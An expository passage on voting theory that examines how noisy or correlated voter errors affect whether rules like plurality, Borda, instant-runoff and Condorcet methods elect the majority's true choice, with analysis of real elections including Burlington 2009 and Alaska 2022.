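With two candidates and known error rates, correcting for the noise is simple. In the first example, X's supporters err 40% of the time and Y's supporters 25%. If the two sides were equally large, X would get 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 42.5% of the ballots. A rule that elects X whenever X gets more than 42.5% elects the candidate the majority truly prefers. With 55% true support, X gets 44.25% of the ballots, and about 4,400 voters are enough for the rule to elect X 99% of the time.

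Correcting the vote shares for noise requires accurate error rates. Suppose X gets 44% of the ballots and Y's supporters vote for X by mistake 25% of the time. If X's supporters vote for Y by mistake 40% of the time, X's true support is 54.3%. If they do so 36% of the time, it is 48.7%, and the majority prefers Y. The ballots are the same in both cases, so no method of counting them can show which candidate the majority prefers.

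Mallows noise with a known φ is also reversible. Don Zagier showed in 1992 that the determinant of the table giving each ballot's weight under each true ranking is never zero. Liu and Moitra (2018) explain in *Efficiently Learning Mixtures of Mallows Models* that two different electorates with the same φ must therefore have different expected profiles. In a large enough electorate, the share of voters with each true ranking can be recovered from the ballots.

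With three candidates and φ = 0.5, the corrected count treats a ballot as 35/9 votes in the contest between X and Y if it ranks them next to each other, and as 7/9 of a vote if Z is in between. The average over all ballots then equals the true margin in expectation. In the example with 55% X-Y-Z, this turns Y's apparent lead of 0.052 into X's true lead of 0.10. Giving ballots with Z in between a fifth of the weight of the others removes the bias towards the Borda result.

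The larger weights also magnify the random variation. By the normal approximation, the corrected count needs about 5,400 ballots to put X ahead of Y 99% of the time, ten times as many as a sample of true rankings would need. At φ = 0.9 it needs about 290,000. Recovering the true rankings is harder. Mao and Wu prove that for two equally large groups of voters, each with its own ranking, the number of ballots must grow in proportion to 1/(1 - φ)⁴ under heavy noise. Halving the distance between φ and 1 then takes 16 times as many ballots, or 64 times as many for four equal groups.

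Head-to-head totals are not enough to recover the voters' rankings. If half the voters have one ranking and half have its reverse, every contest is a tie, whichever ranking it is. The totals are enough to correct the margins for noise when there are three candidates, but not when there are four or more, because the size of the distortion depends on how many places separate two candidates on each ballot, which the totals don't record. With four or more candidates, Copeland, minimax and other rules that use only those totals therefore can't make the full correction.

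All of this requires knowing φ. The expected ballots from the 55-45 electorate at φ = 0.5 could also come from an error-free electorate with those ballots as its true rankings, and Y would be that electorate's Condorcet winner. Evidence about the noise therefore has to come from outside the election. Kahng and colleagues had some because they could test the software's predictions against comparisons that people had actually made.

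When errors depend on the strength of preference, knowing the noise level may not be enough to tell which candidate the majority prefers. With β = 1, X gets 42.3% of the ballots if 55% of voters prefer X by 1 unit and 45% prefer Y by 3, but also if every voter prefers Y by 0.31 units. One ballot from each voter therefore cannot distinguish a true majority for X from unanimous support for Y. Repeated ballots from each voter could, provided that her errors are independent across ballots, because someone who prefers X by 1 unit votes for X 73% of the time and someone who prefers Y by 3 units votes for X only 5% of the time.

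## What if the voters' errors are not independent?

The formula for how large an electorate has to be relies on independent errors, which tend to cancel out. If a false rumour pushes everybody the same way, the errors it causes don't cancel out, and extra voters only make its effect on the result more certain.

### A shock that reaches every voter

Suppose that in a single contest each voter favours the leading candidate with probability ½ + δ + S, where δ is the candidate's usual advantage and S is a random shock, averaging zero, that all voters share. Given the shock, voters err independently.

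Once S has taken some value s, the law of large numbers applies as before. The leader wins with high probability if s is above -δ and loses with high probability if it is below. Her overall chance of a majority therefore tends to

P(S > -δ),

which doesn't depend on the size of the electorate. If δ = 0.02 (an expected margin of 0.04) and S is normal with a standard deviation of 0.03, the limit is Φ(0.02/0.03), or about 75%. The normal approximation gives these chances of a majority for the leader:

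| Voters | Independent errors | Shared shock |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 72% |
| 10,000 | above 99.99% | 74% |
| 1,000,000 | practically certain | 75% |

With this shock, an electorate of any size is no more reliable than 278 independent voters. The limit would reach 99% only if the shock's standard deviation fell below 0.009.

Dependence of this kind is hard to detect by comparing individual voters. The correlation between any two votes is only 0.0036, so two voters picked at random agree 50.26% of the time, compared with 50.08% if their errors were independent.

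Secret ballots don't make voters' errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that voters who never influence one another still share evidence, concepts and circumstances, which correlates their votes. As the electorate grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches the probability that the shared circumstances favour the right answer, plus half the probability that they favour neither. Holding every common cause fixed makes the errors independent, but some combinations of causes are misleading, and most voters will be wrong under those. The entry therefore rejects the claim that huge electorates are infallible.

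The shock model also covers all exchangeable votes. Votes are exchangeable if the probability of any pattern of votes is the same whichever voters cast which votes, and this holds for electorates of every size. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, such votes behave exactly like independent votes with a shared random probability of being correct. As the electorate grows, the probability that the majority is right therefore approaches one only if the shared probability is certain to exceed one half. *Extending the Condorcet Jury Theorem to a generalized jury* (2009) gives a complete solution for this case.

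With three or more candidates, a shock shifts the expected profile of rankings. Suppose that late news in the running example moves voters between A-B-C and B-A-C, and that the size of this swing is roughly normal with a standard deviation of five percentage points. B beats C by 0.30 whatever the swing, and beats A unless more than ten points move towards A-B-C, so B is the ballot Condorcet winner in about 97.7% of large elections. Plurality elects B only if more than ten points move towards B-A-C, which happens in about 2.3% of them. With independent errors, these figures would tend to 100% and zero as the electorate grows.

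If the news is true and changes what voters want, such a swing is not an error, because the ballots correctly record their new preferences.

### How much dependence is harmless

Weaker kinds of dependence fade as the electorate grows. Let c be the expected Condorcet winner and x a rival, and again score each ballot +1 if it ranks c above x and -1 otherwise. The average score M is the pairwise margin on the ballots, and its expected value is μ. Let κ be the average covariance between the scores of two different voters, and suppose that it isn't negative. The variance of M is the sum of the n variances and the n(n - 1) covariances, divided by n². No variance is greater than 1, so

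Var(M) ≤ 1/n + κ.

Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability that a random quantity is at least t away from its expected value to its variance divided by t². Candidate c fails to beat x only if M is at least μ below its expected value, so

P(c fails to beat x) ≤ (1/n + κ)/μ².

Adding up the risks over all m - 1 rivals, with μ now the smallest expected margin and κ the largest average covariance in any of the contests, gives

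P(c is not the ballot Condorcet winner) ≤ (m - 1)(1/n + κ)/μ².

If μ stays fixed and κ tends to zero as the number of voters grows, every Condorcet-consistent rule elects c with high probability. In the shock example, κ stays at 0.0036 however many people vote.

Chebyshev's inequality is much weaker than Hoeffding's. With five candidates, a margin of 0.04 and a risk of 1%, it requires 250,000 voters even if κ is zero, while Hoeffding's requires 7,490 independent voters.

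Stronger guarantees are possible when the pattern of dependence is known. Suppose the electorate consists of independent groups of k voters, such as households, whose members may influence each other in any way. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the groups' total scores, then bounds the probability of error in each contest by exp(-nμ²/(2k)). With groups of ten, the same guarantee therefore requires ten times as many voters as it would if all voters were independent, or 74,900 in the same example.

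In *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, Pivato (2017) proves a general version of the covariance result. It covers rules whose outcome depends only on the average ballot, where each ballot is written as a list of numbers. These rules include plurality, Borda, Kemeny and all Condorcet-consistent rules. If the average expected ballot lies safely inside the region where a rule elects a given candidate, and covariance vanishes, the rule elects that candidate in a large electorate. The result doesn't make plurality more accurate. In the running example, voters with weakly dependent errors still elect A under plurality.

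Pivato also applies the condition to social networks. If voters' errors are correlated only with those of their direct contacts, the condition holds when the average number of contacts grows more slowly than the electorate. A few people can have enormous numbers of contacts as long as the average stays low. The guarantee does not apply if every pair of people is linked with the same fixed probability, because the average then grows in proportion to the electorate. Negative covariances help because errors in opposite directions cancel, and Pivato takes this as an argument for a free press that exposes voters to opposing views.

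A vanishing covariance is sufficient but not necessary. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, studies voters who each copy an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise use their own judgement. If the leader is as likely to be right as the voters, the correlation between two votes is π², whatever the size of the electorate. Yet the right option still wins in the limit if

π < Δ/(1 + Δ),

where Δ is its expected lead in the voters' own judgements. When the leader is wrong, a share π of the votes goes to the wrong option and the lead falls to (1 - π)Δ - π, which is positive exactly under this condition. With Δ = 0.20, the electorate can tolerate a leader whom up to one voter in six copies. With Δ = 0.04, the limit is one in 26. Between two options, a more influential leader decides the election, and the majority is right only as often as the leader is.

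At π = 0.1 the correlation between votes is 0.01, nearly three times as high as in the earlier shock example. This correlation is harmless if Δ = 0.20, because the leader can't move enough votes to overturn the margin, whereas the shock can.

### The effect of a single voter

Häggström, Kalai and Mossel (2004), in *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority*, take a different approach that makes no assumption about the pattern of dependence. They consider two candidates, Alice and Bob, and define a voter's effect as

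P(Alice wins, given that the voter votes for Alice) - P(Alice wins, given that the voter votes for Bob).

The effect measures how closely a vote goes along with the outcome, whether or not the voter has any power to change it. If all voters in an electorate of three or more always vote alike, nobody can change the result alone, but every voter's effect is 1. A voter who always backs the underdog in the polls can have a negative effect.

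Their theorem concerns weighted majority rules, under which each voter has a fixed weight and the candidate with more weight behind her wins. Simple majority is the case of equal weights. Suppose that every voter votes for Alice with the same probability p above ½ and that no voter's effect exceeds e. Then

P(Alice loses) ≤ e · p(1 - p)/(p - ½).

With p = 0.55 and effects of at most 0.01, Alice loses at most 5% of the time.

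The proof is short. When Alice loses, her share of the weight is at most ½, so it is at least p - ½ below its expected value. The weighted average covariance between a vote for Alice and a win for Alice must therefore be at least (p - ½) · P(Alice loses). But each voter's covariance is her effect times p(1 - p), so it is at most e · p(1 - p).

In the shock example, each voter's effect stays near 0.038 as the electorate grows, so the theorem can't guarantee that the leader wins. The small-effects condition is also hard to check without already knowing how reliable the election is. Small effects imply a near-certain win for Alice, and the converse also holds, because for a fixed p a voter's effect is at most P(Alice loses)/(1 - p). Häggström and his co-authors suggest that effects in real elections tend to be large, whatever the size of the society.

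They also give an example in which a shared influence makes a huge electorate barely better than one person. A number t is drawn at random between 0.1 and 1, and each voter votes for Alice with probability t. A single voter then favours Alice 55% of the time, and an unlimited number of voters elect her 55.6% of the time. The majority is still the best available guide to who is better, because accuracy is limited by the information voters receive rather than by how the rule combines it.

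### Why other rules lack this guarantee

Weighted majority rules are the only ones with this guarantee, among rules that treat the two candidates alike and never penalise a candidate for gaining votes. For example, suppose nine voters form three groups of three, each group decides by majority, and the candidate who wins two groups is elected. If Alice gets all three votes in one group and one vote in each of the others, she loses despite leading 5 votes to 4. Suppose the votes always split this way, but the unanimous group and Alice's lone supporters in the other two are chosen at random. Then every voter votes for Alice with probability 5/9, but Bob always wins, so every voter's effect is zero.

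More tiers make this worse. With 81 voters in four tiers of three, Bob can win with 16 votes, so every voter could favour Alice with probability 80% while Bob always won. A weighted majority rule can't fail like this. If Alice always lost, she would never have more than half the weight, so the voters' weighted average probability of voting for her couldn't exceed one half.

These voters may seem to coordinate in an absurd way, so Häggström and colleagues construct a second example, in which votes are only ever positively correlated. Everyone in a family tree has three children. The first ancestor picks a candidate by tossing a fair coin, and each child adopts her parent's choice with probability 99% and the opposite one with probability 1%. Only the last generation votes, and each of their votes is replaced by a vote for Alice with probability 1%. Every voter therefore votes for Alice with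 probability 50.5%.

Suppose each set of three siblings decides by majority, then each set of three such families takes a majority of its results, and so on up the tree. Alice then wins at most 50.5% of the time, however many generations there are, even though each voter's effect tends to zero as the tree grows. A simple majority of the same voters would elect Alice with high probability in the limit, because most pairs of voters are related only through the earliest generations and their votes become nearly uncorrelated. But the electorate must be extremely large, since after 20 generations there are 3.5 billion voters and the correlation between two distant cousins is still about 0.44.

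### Several candidates

Neeman (2018), in *A law of large numbers for weighted plurality*, extends the theorem to elections in which each voter names one of several candidates. A voter's effect is now a sum over the candidates. For each one, it is the candidate's chance of winning given that the voter names her, minus her chance of winning given that the voter names somebody else. Suppose one candidate's expected share of the weighted vote is at least δ ahead of every other's, and no voter's effect exceeds τ. Then the probability that weighted plurality elects someone else is at most τ/(4δ). With a lead of 0.05 and effects of at most 0.01, that is 5%. (The printed proof uses an inequality that holds only if none of the differences in the sum is negative, so the bound needs this as an extra condition.)

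Neeman shows that under any other rule that treats the candidates alike, votes can be correlated so that every voter is more likely to name one candidate than another, but the candidate they are less likely to name always wins.

The favoured candidate in this theorem need not be the Condorcet winner. Even a candidate who is every voter's most likely vote can lose a head-to-head contest. If every voter draws her ranking from the shares in the running example, each voter is more likely to vote for A than for anyone else, but prefers B to A with probability 60%. Small effects then imply that plurality elects A, who is not the Condorcet winner.

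The two-candidate theorem is more useful for finding the Condorcet winner because it applies to ranked ballots one contest at a time. If every voter is more likely than not to rank c above each rival, and each voter's ballot has at most a small effect on each of c's contests, c probably wins all of them, in which case every Condorcet-consistent rule elects c.

### Voters who talk to each other

Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka (2015), in *Ranked Voting on Social Networks*, ask which rules remain reliable when voters' errors are dependent because of conversations and nobody knows who talked to whom. In their model, each candidate has a true quality, and the qualities differ by at least some fixed gap. Every link in the network is a conversation that produces a noisy estimate of each candidate's quality, with normal errors that are independent between conversations. Each voter ranks the candidates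 by a weighted average of the estimates from her conversations. Two voters who talk to each other share an estimate, so their ballots are correlated.

The rule uses only the ballots and should be accurate in the limit, meaning that it returns the true ranking with high probability as the electorate grows. The main condition is that voters with many contacts don't rely too heavily on any one conversation. Equal weights easily satisfy this condition.

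The proof treats voters with fewer than about n^0.75 contacts separately from those with more. A voter with few contacts shares information with few others, so Chebyshev's inequality applies to this group much as it did above. A voter with many contacts may be correlated with a large part of the electorate, but she has averaged so many independent estimates that she almost certainly ranks the candidates correctly. Unlike Pivato's condition on the number of contacts, this argument covers networks in which everyone talks to everyone.

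The results depend on whether all the estimates are equally noisy:

| Rule | Same noise for all candidates | Noise may differ between candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny, Copeland, Schulze, ranked pairs | accurate | accurate |
| Borda | accurate | can elect the wrong candidate |
| Most common ranking on the ballots | accurate | can return the wrong ranking |
| Plurality | can misorder the losers | can elect the wrong candidate |

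Plurality's failure with equal noise is minor. In Procaccia and colleagues' example, every voter ranks the candidates correctly except one poorly connected voter, who may put the worst candidate first. The worst candidate then finishes second with one vote, but the best candidate still wins.

When noise is unequal, Borda can elect the wrong candidate. Suppose X, Y and Z have true qualities of 9, 7 and 3, and the estimates have standard deviations of 17, 2 and 1. A voter with one conversation ranks X above Y 55% of the time and X above Z 64% of the time, so the pairwise rules elect X. Plurality also elects X, who comes first on about 55% of the ballots. But Y beats Z 96% of the time, which gives Y 1.42 Borda points per voter to X's 1.18, so Borda elects Y. The network here is a star, in which one central voter talks to everyone and the others talk only to her. The outer voters share no conversations,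 so their ballots are independent. Borda's failure therefore comes entirely from the unequal noise, as plurality's did when it missed the familiar incumbent W.

The pairwise rules still work when noise is unequal because the proof requires only that every voter is more likely than not to order each pair of candidates correctly, and that voters with many contacts almost never get a pair wrong. The same reasoning extends to many other kinds of noise, and to voters who take a weighted median of what they hear.

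All of this assumes that conversations are independent, although a person with a mistaken opinion would probably repeat it in every conversation. Procaccia and his co-authors also consider the case where each voter has a single opinion. In a star network where the outer voters adopt the central voter's initial opinion, all the ballots are identical. If two candidates' qualities differ by 1 and the central voter's estimate of each has a standard deviation of 1, she orders them correctly 76% of the time. An electorate of any size is then also right 76% of the time, and no reasonable rule that treats all ballots alike can do better.

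A voting rule that uses the structure of the voters' network can select the Condorcet winner if the central voter hears everyone else's initial opinion before she votes. Her ballot then combines many independent estimates, so the rule can count only that ballot.

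## How often do voting rules choose the majority winner in real elections?

Xia tested how often nine voting rules satisfy the Condorcet criterion on real ballots from Preflib, an online library of preference data. He used the 315 files in its election category in which every voter ranked every candidate without ties.

| Rule | Criterion satisfied | Approximate number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff | 99.7% | 1 |
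| Plurality | 96.8% | 10 |
| Borda | 92.4% | 24 |
| Veto | 74.2% | 81 |

Copeland, minimax, Schulze, ranked pairs and Black's rule scored 100%, as they must.

Elections with no Condorcet winner again count as successes, so these figures are at least as high as the rules' Condorcet efficiencies on the same ballots. For example, if only 200 of the 315 elections had a Condorcet winner, plurality's efficiency would be 95% and Borda's 88%.

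Veto's low score is weak evidence about large electorates, because Xia traces it mainly to elections with more candidates than voters. In those elections, several candidates get no last-place votes, and a fixed tie-breaking order often picks one of them over the Condorcet winner. The filter also excludes any election with even one incomplete ballot, which probably rules out most large public elections.

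### American ranked-choice elections

Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, collected the ballots from 182 single-winner instant-runoff elections for political office. They kept only elections in which nobody had a majority of first-place votes, because a candidate with such a majority is the Condorcet winner and always wins under instant-runoff. Of the 182 elections, 181 had a Condorcet winner, and instant-runoff elected 179 of them. The two Condorcet winners who lost were Andy Montroll in Burlington, Vermont, in 2009 and Nick Begich in Alaska in August 2022.

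Two failures in 181 elections is a rate of 1.1%. Graham-Squire and McCune estimate that at least 100 more American elections had a first-round majority, and including them would lower the rate to about 0.7%. Two failures are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the 181 elections were a random sample of such contests, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 4%.

Majority cycles are just as rare in public elections. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, counted the elections with a Condorcet winner in several large collections:

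| Collection | Elections | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1998-2024 | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 98.7% |
| Australian states and cities | 328 | 100% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 73.6% |

The American set includes 28 elections for officers of the American Psychological Association. The online polls are mostly tiny. Those with a Condorcet winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options, so chance and ties strongly affect the results. According to Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion*, Andrew Myers, who runs the polling service, found a Condorcet winner in 83% of its non-political polls with at least 10 votes and in 98.8% of those with at least 300.

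### Burlington and Alaska

Burlington's election had five candidates. When three remained, Kurt Wright, a Republican, had 3,297 votes, Bob Kiss, a Progressive, had 2,982, and Montroll, a Democrat, had 2,554. Instant-runoff voting eliminated Montroll, and Kiss beat Wright in the final round.

Alaska's 2022 special election for the US House had three main candidates. Mary Peltola, a Democrat, received 75,799 first-place votes, and two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Begich, received 58,973 and 53,810. Instant-runoff eliminated Begich, and Peltola then beat Palin. The ballots also show how each pair of candidates would have fared head-to-head. *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2022) reports these figures, and *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (Clelland, 2023) arrives at the same ones.

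| Election | Contest | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Burlington 2009 | Montroll against Kiss | 4,067 to 3,477 |
| | Montroll against Wright | 4,597 to 3,668 |
| | Kiss against Wright | 4,314 to 4,064 |
| Alaska 2022 | Begich against Peltola | 87,859 to 79,451 |
| | Begich against Palin | 101,217 to 63,618 |
| | Peltola against Palin | 91,266 to 86,026 |

Both elections resemble the running example, in which most voters find B acceptable but too few rank B first. Plurality would not have elected the Condorcet winner either, since Wright would have won in Burlington and Peltola in Alaska. Borda would have elected the Condorcet winners, Montroll and Begich, if each unranked candidate gets the average of the remaining points.

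Burlington's voters repealed instant-runoff voting a year later, by 52% to 48%, although Kiss faced other problems by then. The city has since brought it back.

### Could chance explain these results?

Perhaps Begich and Montroll were not really the majority's choice and only came out ahead through random errors on the ballots. Or perhaps they were, and bad luck cost them the first places they needed. If voters' errors are independent, Hoeffding's inequality can test both ideas. In terms of votes, its bound on the chance of a lead of g among n ballots, if the expected lead was zero or negative, is

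exp(-g²/(2n)).

A ballot that expresses no preference between the two scores 0, which the inequality allows.

| Lead on the ballots | Votes | Chance if the expected lead was zero or negative |
|---|---|---|
| Begich over Peltola, head-to-head | 8,408 | less than 1 in 10⁸¹ |
| Palin over Begich, first places | 5,163 | less than 1 in 10³⁰ |
| Montroll over Kiss, head-to-head | 590 | at most 3 in a billion |
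| Kiss over Montroll, first places | 428 | at most 3 in 100,000 |

The other relevant leads are larger, so independent errors can't explain either result. In both cases, the expected profile had a Condorcet winner with too few first-place votes to avoid elimination, so the voting rule caused the failure. Ten times as many voters of the same kind would have made the same failures more certain.

Shocks that affect many voters at once are harder to rule out. If 2,582 Alaskans, 1.4% of those voting, had put Begich first instead of Palin, instant-runoff would have eliminated Palin and elected Begich. In Burlington, 215 voters moving from Kiss to Montroll, or 2.4%, would have elected Montroll. One good debate can move that many people, so luck may well have decided these elections, but this kind of luck does not average out in a larger electorate.

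Chance could easily have produced the cycles in the two American elections without a Condorcet winner. In a Minneapolis council race in 2021, Robin Wonsley Worlobah beat Yusra Arab by 15 votes, Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225, and Gordon beat Worlobah by 73. About 8,000 voters ranked Worlobah or Arab above the other. If each of them had been equally likely to prefer either candidate, one would have led by 15 or more about 87% of the time. Had eight of Worlobah's voters preferred Arab, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner and would also have won the instant-runoff count. In an Oakland school board race in 2022, the smallest lead in the cycle was 46 votes, and reversing it would have made the actual winner, Mike Hutchinson, the Condorcet winner.

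### Voters and candidates on a line

Another way to estimate how often rules fail is to give voters and candidates positions on issues and assume that voters rank nearer candidates higher. The simplest version of this spatial model spreads voters evenly along a left-right line from 0 to 1. The candidate closest to the median voter, at 0.5, is always the Condorcet winner, because more than half the voters are closer to her than to any given rival.

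If voters are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the candidates stand at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the middle candidate beats each of the others by 60 to 40. But only voters between 0.4 and 0.6 rank her first, so first choices split 40-20-40 and instant-runoff eliminates her. Political scientists call this a centre squeeze.

If the candidates' positions are random, one can calculate exactly how often each rule elects the Condorcet winner in a very large electorate. In the first two columns of results, the candidates are spread evenly over the whole line, like the voters. In the last two, they are all very close to the median voter. Veto breaks ties at random.

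| Rule | 3 candidates, spread out | 4 candidates, spread out | 3 candidates, crowded | 4 candidates, crowded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 61.1% | 44.4% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Instant-runoff | 80.6% | 65.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Borda | 83.3% | 87.5% | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Veto | 50.0% | 37.5% | 50.0% | 37.5% |

With 10,000 voters the random error in a candidate's share is only about half a percentage point, so the results would barely change.

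Plurality and instant-runoff always succeed when the Condorcet winner is the leftmost or rightmost candidate, because she then has a majority of first places. They fail when rivals on both sides take most of her first places. This happens more often when all the candidates are close to the median voter, because almost nobody then ranks the candidates in between first. Such crowding doesn't change Borda's figures, because moving all the candidates towards the centre in proportion leaves the order of their Borda scores the same. Borda fails only when the Condorcet winner is the leftmost or rightmost candidate. Veto never elects the leftmost or rightmost candidate, because only those two get last places.

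Plurality elects the Condorcet winner steadily less often as candidates are added. The Condorcet winner is the median voter's first choice, so plurality elects that candidate only if the median voter belongs to the largest group of supporters. As the number of candidates grows, every group shrinks and plurality's efficiency tends to zero. With five candidates spread over the line, plurality's efficiency is 34% and Borda's is 77%.

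In *A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules*, Zhang, Killewald and colleagues (2025) simulated more than half a million US Senate elections, taking voters' positions from the American National Election Studies survey. They varied the number of candidates, polarisation, party loyalty, the type of primary and how many voters left rankings incomplete. Plurality and instant-runoff came last among eight rules on every measure, including how often they elected the majority's choice. The Condorcet-consistent rules differed little from one another.

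A voting rule can miss the Condorcet winner without electing a terrible candidate. McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?*, studied how often instant-runoff elects the weakest of three candidates, using four definitions of weakest, such as the lowest Borda score or the most last places. In most of their models this happened at most 5% of the time, with higher rates only in extremely polarised electorates. Instant-runoff can't elect a Condorcet loser, apart from ties. It also can't elect the candidate with the most last places if voters rank all three candidates by position on a line.

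### Why the figures differ

Instant-runoff fails to elect the Condorcet winner in about 1% of the contested American elections. In large three-candidate elections, it fails in almost 4% under impartial culture and in 19% when voters and candidates are placed on a line.

Impartial culture and models that place candidates on a line differ mainly in how many first-place votes the Condorcet winner gets. Under impartial culture the candidates have no positions, so a candidate who does well in head-to-head contests usually has many first-place votes too. On a line, being in the middle helps her in head-to-head contests but reduces her first-place votes. Instant-runoff therefore performs better under impartial culture than on a line.

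Real elections are also easier because most have only one or two strong candidates, whereas the model on the line draws all the candidates in the same way. Parties and primaries thin out the field before the general election. A clear favourite usually has the most first places and wins every head-to-head contest, so the rules agree. Burlington and Alaska are predictable exceptions, since each had three strong candidates, with the Condorcet winner between the other two. Graham-Squire and McCune similarly note that in Alaska, Begich and Palin split the Republican vote and Palin was unusually polarising.

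Researchers still disagree about how often voting rules miss the majority winner. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods* covers about 4,000 real elections, roughly half of them political. Instant-runoff and the Condorcet-consistent rules elected the same candidate in an overwhelming majority of them. In millions of elections that the institute's team generated from the Cooperative Election Study, another large American survey, the Condorcet-consistent rules did only slightly better. These results are hard to reconcile with the large gap that Zhang and colleagues report.

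Incomplete ballots may account for some of the difference. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) uses a spatial model and the same survey as IMD, and finds that the gap between the two kinds of rule largely disappears once voters can leave candidates unranked. But Zhang and colleagues still found a gap with incomplete ballots, so this can't be the whole explanation. The real elections seem the better guide to how often the rules disagree today, and the simulations to what could happen if more elections had three or four strong candidates.

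### What incomplete ballots hide

Almost all the studies of public elections treat the candidates a voter leaves off her ballot as tied for last, which can change who the ballot Condorcet winner is. If every voter names only one candidate, each head-to-head contest compares first-place votes, so the plurality leader is the Condorcet winner and every rule appears to choose the right winner.

In the running example, B beats A by 60 to 40 on complete ballots. If more than 57% of the voters in each group rank only their first choice, B loses more than 20 of the 35 points it gets from C's supporters, and A becomes the ballot Condorcet winner. Plurality and instant-runoff then count as choosing the Condorcet winner, even though the voters' preferences haven't changed.

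Some ballots don't let voters rank every candidate. Minneapolis lets people rank only three, and its 2013 mayoral election had 35 candidates. In 72 of the 182 American elections, the ballot had too few rankings to cover all the candidates, so some of the 179 apparent successes may be failures that can't be detected from the ballots.

The two known failures are robust to incomplete ballots. In Alaska, 30% of voters ranked only one candidate, including 21,272 who ranked only Palin. At least 70% of these Palin voters would have had to prefer Peltola to Begich to cancel Begich's lead of 8,408 votes over Peltola, but only 10% of the Palin voters who ranked a second candidate chose Peltola. If the rest had split in the same proportions, Begich's lead would have tripled to about 25,600 votes. Begich would still beat Palin even if every voter who ranked only Peltola preferred Palin. In Burlington,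 73% of the 1,289 people who ranked only Wright would have had to prefer Kiss to Montroll to cancel Montroll's lead, but 25% of Wright's voters who ranked one of the two second chose Kiss.

### Strategy and the preferences behind the ballots

Voters may also misreport their preferences, which can make a rule look better than it is. If enough of Palin's supporters had expected her to lose to Peltola and ranked Begich first, the ballots would show Begich as a Condorcet winner who won easily. They would not show that he would have lost if those supporters had voted sincerely.

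Graham-Squire and McCune found little sign of this. They consider Alaska's the only election in their collection where voters could have worked out that such a switch would help. Three months later the same three candidates ran again, with a fourth who got less than 2%, and Palin still had about 5,000 more first-place votes than Begich. Peltola was the Condorcet winner this time and won. This is only one case, and it involves only instant-runoff voting.

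A bigger difficulty with plurality is that Xia's 96.8% describes what the rule would have done with complete rankings. In an actual plurality election, some voters abandon their favourite for a candidate with a better chance, and some candidates don't run for fear of splitting the vote. This could make plurality more or less likely to elect the Condorcet winner, and ranked ballots can't show which. Zhang and colleagues say their simulations also leave out strategy by voters and candidates, as well as errors on ballots.

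All of these studies compare the winner with the ballot Condorcet winner, and none has data on the true one. Among Alaskans who ranked Begich or Peltola above the other, Begich led by 52.5% to 47.5%. If 5% of the voters who truly preferred Peltola had ranked Begich above her by mistake, and nobody had made the opposite mistake, voters' true preferences would have been evenly split. For Montroll's lead over Kiss, the figure is 8%. Errors that lopsided seem unlikely, but counting the ballots could not reveal them.
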